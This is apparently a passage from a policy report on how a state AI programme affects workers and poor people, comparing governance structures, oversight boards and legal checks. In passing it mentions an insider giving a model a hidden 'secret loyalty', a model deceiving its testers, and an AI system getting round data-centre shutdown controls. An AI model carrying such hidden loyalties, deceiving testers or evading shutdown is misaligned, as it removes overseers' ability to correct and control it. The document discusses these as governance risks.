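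A guarantee about total wages also doesn't guarantee any particular worker's pay. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model with three kinds of worker. For those who compete with AI, pay follows the price of AI, so it falls in absolute terms as AI improves, even if few of them lose their jobs. Pay rises in line with GDP for workers in the rest of the economy, whom AI can't replace, and faster than GDP for those whose work complements AI.

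Such losses can also occur in Restrepo's model. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, wages change gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but the algorithms aren't good enough yet, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and pay for a skill can drop suddenly. A state that spent heavily on chips would push its economy towards the second case, which is a reason to have help ready before the system works.

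Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about average wages. The American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Output per hour had to grow by about 16 per cent to offset this, and it grew by much more. Using data from 12 rich countries, Autor and Kausik estimate that a further fall in the labour share would raise the average wage in all of them. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share would go with a wage rise of about 2.4 per cent.

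But Autor and Kausik's American data end in 2019, before generative AI, and a fall in the labour share from 60 to 40 per cent is far larger than any in the American record. They also assume competitive markets, and they expect wages to fall if the labour share falls because a few firms have gained market power. That matters for a state programme that gives one contractor most of the compute. Even when average wages rise, the two expect more inequality.

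Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with capital when their relative cost changes. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers workers' share of national income if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only above a second, higher threshold. Between the two, wages rise while workers' share falls. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that most estimates put the elasticity well below 1. But those estimates are based on machines that needed people to run them. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, argues that labour and capital have complemented each other until now, and that full automation would end this. Past data can't settle the question, so an assessor should estimate the gains and losses for elasticities both below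 and above 1.

Ownership matters in all these models. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares futures much like those in the table. If people remain essential to some tasks, inequality rises for a time and then falls back towards its old level. If AI can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. Ownership of that capital is concentrated in the United States. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares.

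Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave markets and preferences vague, so their model shows the direction of change but not its size. In the model, if a country buys its AI from abroad and foreigners own the machines, the profits leave, and the country may look fairly equal only because its own rich people have missed out too. An assessor should therefore report how much people have to live on as well as the gap between them.

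### The evidence from the labour market so far

The most detailed evidence concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations where AI can do the most tasks, and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

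Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys and when they account for the education an occupation requires. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

The sample covers only full-time staff at firms that used ADP throughout, and it includes few very small firms and too little retail and restaurant work. It therefore omits many of the lowest-paid workers.

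Estimates of how many white-collar jobs are missing depend heavily on the baseline. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US that the United States has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–19 path. Measured from April 2023, the loss is about 700,000, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Two dozen major companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, and some of them may have an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs.

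Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. It also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, warns against subtracting one from the other. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that nobody refilled, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished. The gains and losses also fall on different people, since few graphic designers can quickly become electricians.

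Older workers may do worse after losing a job. Goldman found that people aged 35 and over fared worst after AI-related layoffs, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This is compatible with the ADP findings, because young people can struggle to find a first job while older people struggle to get rehired. An assessment that followed only one age group would miss one of these problems.

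McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 6 to 16 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that only one in seven of them could change occupation with little or no retraining. More than 70 per cent of the decline in employment could be in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, while about 60 per cent of the growth could be in the highest-paid two fifths. These forecasts depend on how fast firms adopt AI.

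### Who uses AI

People and firms that already have advantages tend to use AI more. Lichtenberg reports that a quarter of American workplaces used it by late 2026, but more than 60 per cent did in computing and publishing. Growth had slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten staff. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 per cent of adults who had not gone beyond high school. Education is only a rough guide to income, so an assessor would want figures for both.

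The gaps between countries are wider. In Anthropic's 2025 figures, Singapore's share of the use of Claude models was more than four times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was about a fifth of its population share. Those figures cover one company's product and will have changed since. Use is also a poor measure of benefit, because a call-centre worker may use AI all day and still lose her job to it, and a shareholder may profit from AI without using it.

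### Which measurements should trigger a review

Layoffs that companies blame on AI would make a bad trigger, because they can fall even if the danger hasn't passed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but for only 1,265 in October. According to the same article, Goldman's economists expect AI to displace about one in 11 workers, and they find that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns. In their outlook for 2027, they expect the larger effects to come in later years, as Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

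Better triggers would ignore the reasons companies give. The law might require a review if real pay for the lowest-paid fifth fell for two quarters running, unemployment rose by half a percentage point, or the shortfall for young workers in exposed jobs reached 25 per cent. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement. The unemployment trigger is included because a recession could bring several years of postponed layoffs at once.

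Some of the data already exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses ADP's payroll records to track employment by age and exposure to AI. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) describes what the US government collects. But a state shouldn't rely on a private company's goodwill for its warning system, so the programme's founding law should secure access to payroll data.

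### Legal duties to assess

British public bodies already have to think about unequal effects before they act. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to end discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex. Judges have held that officials must meet it before and during the decision, with an open mind, and can't delegate it. A court can quash a decision that breaks the duty. But a minister who has properly considered the harm to a group may still go ahead with the decision.

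The duty has gaps that matter for an AI programme. It doesn't cover poverty, so it wouldn't require anyone to consider the effects on households without capital. The UK Supreme Court held in 2023 that it doesn't extend to people living abroad. A lab that only sells a model to the government probably falls outside it. The Act also allows proportionate exceptions for national security.

Scotland fills the first of these gaps. Since 2018 the Fairer Scotland Duty has required Scottish ministers, councils and other listed bodies to consider, in their strategic decisions, how to reduce inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. The official guidance counts low wealth as well as low income, so the duty would cover the eight households in the example. But it doesn't bind UK government departments, so a programme run from London could build in Scotland without meeting it, unless a Scottish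 body also had a strategic decision to make. Wales has had a similar duty since 2021.

The United States has moved the other way. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1994 order that told federal agencies to look for disproportionate health and environmental effects on minority and low-income communities. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. That December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules for organisations it funds. Workers can still sue on that basis, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The April order also doesn't forbid agencies to study who loses by income or region. But an American programme would face little outside pressure to do so, and Congress would have to put the duty in the founding law.

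The EU AI Act also requires some public bodies to assess how certain AI systems could affect people's rights before using them, but this requirement applies to using a system, not to deciding whether to build one.

### How assessments fail

The most common failure is doing the assessment after the real decision has been made. In 2020 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the British duty, found that the Home Office had breached that duty with its "hostile environment" immigration rules. The rules had denied work, housing and health care to members of the Windrush generation, Caribbean migrants who had lived in Britain legally for decades. The Home Office had repeatedly ignored or played down warnings. Anyone can check for this failure by comparing the date of the assessment with the date of the first large contract, and by seeing whether the assessment changed anything,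 since one that changed nothing probably came too late.

A misleading average is harder to spot because it can be accurate. In the ADP data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent for all ages combined, which does not show what happened to young workers. A reader should look for how the worst-off group fares in the worst scenario. If the assessment gives only a mean, or a single row for "workers", the assessor either did not examine this or did not report it.

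Secrecy can hide both failures. South Wales Police used facial recognition software whose maker wouldn't reveal its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the police had still broken the equality duty, because they had never satisfied themselves that the software wasn't biased by race or sex. In a state AI programme, officials may have good reason to hide the location of chips or the details of a model. But the list of groups, the baseline and the estimated losses reveal much less, so refusing to publish even those is a warning sign.

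A security-cleared assessor could fix part of this problem. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation already does similar work, reading secret material and writing reports that ministers must lay before Parliament. An assessor for the AI programme could check the estimates against the real plans, confirm that the government made them before signing contracts, and publish a summary of who loses and roughly how much. The legislature should appoint the assessor and receive the full report in private. The government could cut passages from the summary for security reasons, but it should have to mark each cut.

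The assessor couldn't replace the people affected. A clerk may know that the promised retraining centre is two hours away by bus, but she can't correct a plan she isn't allowed to read. The assessor also depends on the programme for information, and can't stop a bad decision by describing it. The legislature could reduce some of these problems by releasing no money until the summary is public, but this works only if somebody outside the programme has the power to withhold the money.

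## Choose how many projects there are and who can overrule them

A legislature can threaten to withhold money from a programme that still needs it. That threat loses most of its force if the programme later earns its own income or the armed forces come to depend on it. Anyone who wants to overrule the people in charge then needs some other leverage, and what is available depends largely on how many projects there are and who owns them. Disadvantaged people will seldom have such leverage themselves, so they depend on someone else who has it and has a reason to use it for them.

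The table compares five possible structures by who can stop the developer and what people without wealth or influence could claim.

| Structure | Who can stop the developer | Poor residents' claim | Claim of poor people abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | The government that runs it, its legislature and its courts | An equal stake as citizens, if the state honours it | None by right |
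| Several regulated companies | Regulators and courts; rivals can expose faults | Lower prices, and whatever the state taxes | Lower prices |
| A coalition of states | Member governments | Their government's share of the profits | A small reserved share, perhaps without a vote |
| Open global investment | Shareholders and the host government | Taxes on profits, and dividends if they own shares | Mostly what funds or charities buy for them |
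| No race to superintelligence | Other states that have agreed to hold back | Continued demand for their work | Continued demand for their work |

### One national project

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that replacing several Western projects with a single one would make power more concentrated, partly because the single project would have no rivals. It would have the compute and researchers that several projects would otherwise have shared, and few people outside it would have the skill to spot wrongdoing. An insider could, for instance, give the system a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve one person's interests, with less risk that an outside expert would find it.

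Outsiders would also get less access to advanced AI, because a project without competitors loses little by selling late, at a high price or not at all. The project and the executive would become less independent of each other, because a president with limited time for AI projects would give a single one more attention and more state resources.

Each of these changes removes someone a poor person could turn to. If a tenants' group suspects that a state system treats its members unfairly, it can ask a rival company's engineers to test the system. If there were only one project, the group would have to ask that project to test its own system.

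Hadshar and Davidson consider several safeguards. The state could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. It could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians, and require it to be open about what its systems can do. But the project would share its models only as a matter of policy, and a policy is easier to reverse than a company's need to sell to survive. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring the checks once it had "huge amounts of power", and they had not seen a plan that came close to an answer.

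The main arguments for centralising are that it reduces racing and improves security. Companies may skimp on safety when they fear losing to one another, and merging them removes much of that pressure. A single project also gives spies fewer systems to break into and can use the government's best defences. People without influence benefit too, since a stolen model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would endanger them.

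These benefits are less certain than they look. China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up, and trying harder to steal the weights. A single project much bigger than the ones it replaced would also have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. A government could instead make several companies meet the same security standards and regulate the race between them.

Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure whether a single project would be better than several, but guess that it would be worse because it would concentrate power. They think the design matters more than the number of projects. One compromise they suggest is a central project that does only the initial training and safety testing, and must share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. This would preserve some competition in the services that poor people use. But the companies would depend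 on the project for their next model, so they might hesitate to criticise it.

### Several regulated companies

Competition can let people afford much more. Suppose a legal-aid charity has $50,000 a year to spend on an AI system that costs its supplier $10 a case to run. A sole supplier might charge $50 a case, so the charity could pay for 1,000 cases. If competition pushed the price down to $12.50, it could pay for 4,000. But the suppliers' total profit would fall from $40,000 to $10,000, leaving the state less to tax. People with no money and no charity to help them would get nothing at either price.

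Rival companies also have reasons to examine each other's systems, and Hadshar and Davidson count this as a partial remedy for the competitive pressure to cut corners. Such scrutiny works best for faults that paying customers care about. If a model serves employers well but makes their cleaners' working lives worse, no competitor gains much by pointing it out. A regulator has to look for such harm, and it probably won't unless the law requires it to.

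Having several companies also doesn't guarantee several independent centres of power. If they all rent compute from one supplier or get most of their revenue from one ministry, that supplier or ministry can overrule all of them.

### A coalition of states

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for a joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave countries votes according to how much they invested in it and used it. The founders would be the United States and eight allies that share intelligence with it or are essential to making chips. Members would agree to train frontier models only with the project's approval, and the project would hire companies to do the work.

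The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders together 15 per cent. Another 23 per cent would go on sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. The last 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that would be divided equally among them and half according to population.

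Malawi, one of the poorest countries in the world, has about 22 million people. If 195 countries with 8.2 billion people qualified, its share would be:

5% ÷ 195 + 5% × (22 million ÷ 8.2 billion) ≈ 0.026% + 0.013% ≈ 0.039%

If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, Malawi would receive about $390 million, or $18 a person, while the American share would be about $1,500 a person. The equal shares help small countries, since dividing the whole 10 per cent by population would give Malawi only about $270 million. But the money would go to Malawi's government, and the draft treaty wouldn't require it to spend any of this on poor people.

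Malawi's equity may not carry a vote. MacAskill ties votes to equity, but his draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, while non-members in good standing get a fraction of the profits. A board seat requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. Even India, the most populous country, would get only about 0.9 per cent from the reserved equity, without investing anything.

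A vote would bring little influence anyway. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what principles it must follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they would never need an outside vote. They could also take away Malawi's share, because whether a country is in good standing is a major decision.

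The allies could lose their ability to block the United States, because companies can buy equity but can't vote with it. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, and only the other 77 per cent counted in votes, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes and could reach two-thirds by itself. The only remaining check in the voting rules would be the requirement that the founders agree separately, which the draft treaty omits.

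The plan's physical safeguards are stronger. Half of the compute would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Nobody could decrypt the model weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards would protect Japan or Germany from an American takeover, but no poor country would hold a decryption key.

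MacAskill concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. A purely American project that shared nothing would be worse for Malawi and would go against the Risk Compensation Principle.

### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. This model is close to the present arrangement, so it would need no treaty and little public money.

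Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to argue that his model is more equal than a national project. If a fraction p of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a national project in which they all had equal stakes would have a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

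But these figures don't show what happens to the poor. A homeless American would have the same stake in the national project as a billionaire, but none in the global company. A farm labourer in Malawi would have no stake in either. The global company scores better largely because it includes investors in other countries, many of whom are well off.

Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks which realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that charities, religious organisations or state funds could buy shares for them, though even 0.1% of a company worth $5 trillion would cost $5 billion. Taxes on profits would spread the gains further, but most of the revenue would normally go to the country where the company is incorporated.

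The protection for investors could cause more trouble. Bostrom wants governments to make expropriation as difficult as possible and to pledge not to impose confiscatory taxes. That pledge might constrain a later government that needed to tax an enormous windfall to support people who had lost their jobs. A state that chooses this model should therefore set the tax, or reserve shares for itself, before it invites investors.

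Bostrom also thinks wide ownership would make a seizure of power less likely. The company and the government could restrain each other, and rich people at home and abroad would lose money if either broke the rules. These checks protect poor people only when they want the same thing as the shareholders.

### No race to superintelligence

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption used to justify a race to superintelligence, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. If the assumption is true, rival states have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that could defeat the great powers would be catastrophic, and whoever did control it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project that has to be fast and secret also leaves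 the public no time to influence how its leaders will use that power.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it believes the others will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each of two states. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the chance that the rival holds back is p, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is better when p is greater than one in nine. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, as long as each state believes the chance that the other is holding back is higher than that.

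The result depends on how much leaders value winning. If a president thought that racing alone was worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections could also become harder. The data centres that such a project needs today are too big to hide, but better algorithms could let it use smaller ones.

Some people inside the industry support restraint. In a July 2026 statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, a California congressman.

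Under restraint, employers and governments would still need people who work for a living, an advantage none of the ownership schemes can offer. Restraint wouldn't stop existing AI from displacing workers, though, since Katzke and Futerman would limit only the most advanced general systems. It would also delay any cures or cheap services that superintelligence might bring, and a ten-year delay could hurt a sick person in a poor country more than a healthy person in a rich one.

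### Checks inside a project

If a government centralises the work, it can still build checks into the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board binding authority over it. Technical staff would have to show the board that a model was safe before training it, after the main stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more data or computers. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step.

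Any technician could halt a training run immediately, but the longer it stayed halted, the more senior the approval it would need. An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check that staff followed the rules, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe. Staff could also raise concerns anonymously with a panel, through a representative, and appeal its decision.

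These checks don't cover distribution, partly because Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible. She has a good reason, since a small board that also decided how to use the system would itself concentrate control. She leaves the wider concentration of power out of scope. An engineer who discovered that a model was deceiving its testers could stop the work, but no body would have a duty to act if an engineer learned that the project was about to cut off hospitals to free up compute for the army.

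A legislature could extend these checks fairly easily. Auditors could compare the distributional assessment with what the project did, and the panel could hear complaints about harm to particular groups. The board could refuse to approve wider use until the outside assessor had reported. But elected representatives should decide which losses are acceptable, because expertise in AI safety doesn't qualify anyone to make that decision.

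Making the checks independent is harder. Hastings-Woodhouse's closest model for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for nuclear power. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 and one of the commission's members that June. A board or auditor that the president can dismiss is a weak check on a project the president runs.

### Civilian control after the Manhattan Project

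The original Manhattan Project had hardly any outside checks. Congress could have withheld the money, but Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman didn't find out until after President Roosevelt's death.

After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against a bill that would have allowed serving officers to run atomic research. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead. On 1 January 1947 the army handed its laboratories and factories to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commission had to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". So a government can take a programme like this away from its armed forces, although the United States did so only after they had used the bomb.

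Civilian control did not protect the people with the least power. For years the commission was the only buyer of American uranium ore, and many of the miners were Navajo. Government doctors began studying the miners' health in 1950, when there was already evidence from Europe that working in such mines caused lung cancer, but they didn't warn the men. The commission maintained that mine safety was outside its authority. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until 1990. The miners needed someone with a duty to investigate how the programme affected them and the right to publish the findings.

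### Whether a developer can refuse the state

A company that sells AI to a state may try to rule out certain uses. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a supplier's products in defence work.

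Courts have reached different conclusions about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

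The government has a serious case. A commander has to know that a system will work during an operation, and a supplier that can alter it might make it fail, whatever the supplier's motives. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic's directors, and a company that could veto surveillance might also veto a welfare programme it disliked.

The case for Anthropic is that a state that punishes one supplier for setting conditions discourages the others from setting them. Until the legislature acts, a company's refusal may be the only check on a new use of AI. This check matters most to minorities and people who can't afford a lawyer, because they would find it hardest to challenge mass surveillance afterwards.

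Refusal would be a limited check even if the state never punished it. A state with several suppliers can usually find a willing one. AIChief's *Senate Democrats push to enshrine Anthropic's AI guardrails on weapons, surveillance* contrasts Anthropic's position with a deal that its competitor OpenAI signed. In a single state-run project, only the employees could refuse.

It would be better to put such limits in a statute. They could then apply no matter who built the system, and voters could hold someone responsible for them. In June 2026, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would set rules for the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and domestic mass surveillance (Office of Sen. Schiff, *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails*, 2026).

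### What the bills of late 2026 would protect

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

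These bills are mainly meant to prevent disasters. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as protecting public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and doesn't mention disadvantaged groups. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER, which provided for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Poor people gain as much as anyone from avoiding a catastrophe, but a model that passed every safety test could still put them out of work or misjudge their benefit claims.

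Some provisions could help disadvantaged groups indirectly. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could add its own rules on discrimination or access. Liability could bring compensation to a poor victim if she could find out which model had harmed her and get a lawyer. The SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which might give workers more time to adjust, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

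The bills are poorly suited to a state programme. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so a president who ran a national project would also control its regulator. Definitions written for companies can also leave gaps. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the July version of FRONTIER counted a developer as "large" if it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. A government lab that sold nothing might therefore have been exempt from the annual independent audit required of large developers.

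The administration has moved faster than Congress on audits. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If Congress also wants auditors to examine who gains and who loses, it will have to write that into the law.

### The checks that are hardest to undo

A check tends to last longer when more people would have to agree to remove it, and when the project can't remove it alone. A president can revoke an executive order alone, and a project's leaders can change its internal rules whenever they want. Repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, lasted until Congress abolished it in 1974. But a president can weaken a statute while it is still in force by dismissing the people who enforce it. A treaty involves foreign governments, but a state that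 no longer needs them can withdraw.

Physical control is stronger, because it doesn't depend on a court or on anyone's good faith. Bostrom describes data centres that would keep running only while they received signed messages from enough countries, so a large group of countries could stop them but no single country could. Once the hardware was in place, this control would be difficult to undo, unless somebody copied the weights to other computers or the AI system found a way round it.

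Rivals with comparable systems are also hard to get rid of, since the leading project would have to buy, ban or outrun all of them. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring that project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) as its best model. Nobody can take weights back once other people have copies, which makes this check hard to undo, but also means that selling them would be a permanent mistake if one of those models turned out to help terrorists.

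An agreement not to build superintelligence is easier to reverse, because any party can start building. But while it lasts, it leaves the other checks in place, including workers' leverage.

The most durable checks mostly belong to states and companies that are already powerful and have no particular reason to use them for anybody else. A designer can try to tie poor people's claims to those checks. In a coalition, a group of poorer countries could hold some of the keys, and the founders could agree not to decrypt a new model until the project had paid those countries their share. In a national programme, the founding law could make the project's authority to operate expire every two years unless the legislature renewed it after reading the assessor's report. A government that wanted to ignore the losers would then have to win a vote, whereas under an ordinary reporting duty it could ignore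 them by doing nothing.

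## Use scarce experts without letting them set the aims

A legislature that has to renew the programme every two years will still need someone to explain what the system can do. Most people who could explain it work for the programme or for companies that want its contracts. The designer therefore needs a way to use their knowledge without letting them choose whom the system serves.

### Why so few people can do the work

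Perhaps 200 people in China could lead the large-scale pre-training of an AI model, which is the first and most expensive stage of building it. This estimate comes from a recruiter in 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article about the Chinese market for AI researchers. Recruiters earn money from scarcity and may exaggerate it, but a personnel manager at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also remembers a list of only a few hundred core researchers in 2024.

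Researchers call what they know a "recipe". It covers the model's size, the data mixture, the order of training and many small tricks. They learn it largely by trial and error, and few people get the chance because one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute. Recruiters think only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy pre-training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) explains that even well-known American founders need billions of dollars to compete.

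OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees received stock worth an average of $1.5 million each in 2025 (Fortune, 2026), and some of its top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its share-sale filing (cited in EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). They cost the company an average of about $107,000 each a month (Kabir, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). These averages include salespeople and lawyers, and most of Anthropic's employee costs were stock.

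The ordinary US civil-service pay scale stops at about $200,000, so the government would have to hire most of these researchers through contractors or pay them outside the scale. It could afford this, since 200 researchers at $10 million each would cost $2 billion a year. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers also want compute, freedom to choose their technical approach, and influence over what gets built. A state programme can offer them compute and freedom to choose their methods, but it shouldn't recruit them by letting them decide whom the system serves.

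Secrecy makes the group smaller still. A security clearance can take months and usually excludes foreign citizens. American investigators also count unpaid debts against an applicant, which is harder on people who grew up poor. Companies also restrict when researchers can change jobs. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some from joining a rival for six to 12 months, while paying their normal salaries.

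A programme may need fewer people as AI does more of the research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", which means getting AI to improve AI. Some researchers told Axios they expect this to weaken their bargaining power. A state would then depend less on a few top researchers. But a project that needs 20 researchers instead of 200 also has fewer people who could refuse to build something harmful or warn outsiders about it.

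### The argument for rule by those who know, and Dahl's reply

Experts would avoid some mistakes that voters and legislators would make. A minister who can't tell a serious safety finding from a quirk of one test might release a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one, and with superintelligence the mistake might be permanent. Plato thought all government needed expert knowledge and wanted specially trained guardians to rule. LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* raises a problem for anyone who defends democracy by its results: if some people can know the right decision without a vote, why not leave it to them?

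The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl replied with the hardest case he could find, nuclear weapons, in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. He argued that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the common good instead of their own, and that the people who ran nuclear policy had no special claim to the moral understanding or the will.

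Deciding which cities to target, or whether to retaliate after an attack, is a moral choice. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made such choices were morally wiser than others, and he suspected that specialising might even dull their judgement. AI labs likewise choose researchers for their skill at training models, which is no evidence that they can judge fairly between the needs of a hospital and those of an army.

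Dahl also thought that expert knowledge was narrower than it looked. Specialists know one subject well and necessarily neglect others, and their advice often rests on untested assumptions about how the world works. For example, when American planners put several warheads on each missile, critics using common sense correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and make arms control harder. As late as 1982, the American air-defence command's warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply. An engineer who can protect model weights may likewise know nothing about how a benefits office treats its claimants.

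Even perfect technical knowledge would not settle how much risk to accept. Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 people. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on one's attitude to risk. Most people choose the first programme, but prefer the second when the experimenters describe the same results as deaths instead of lives saved, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

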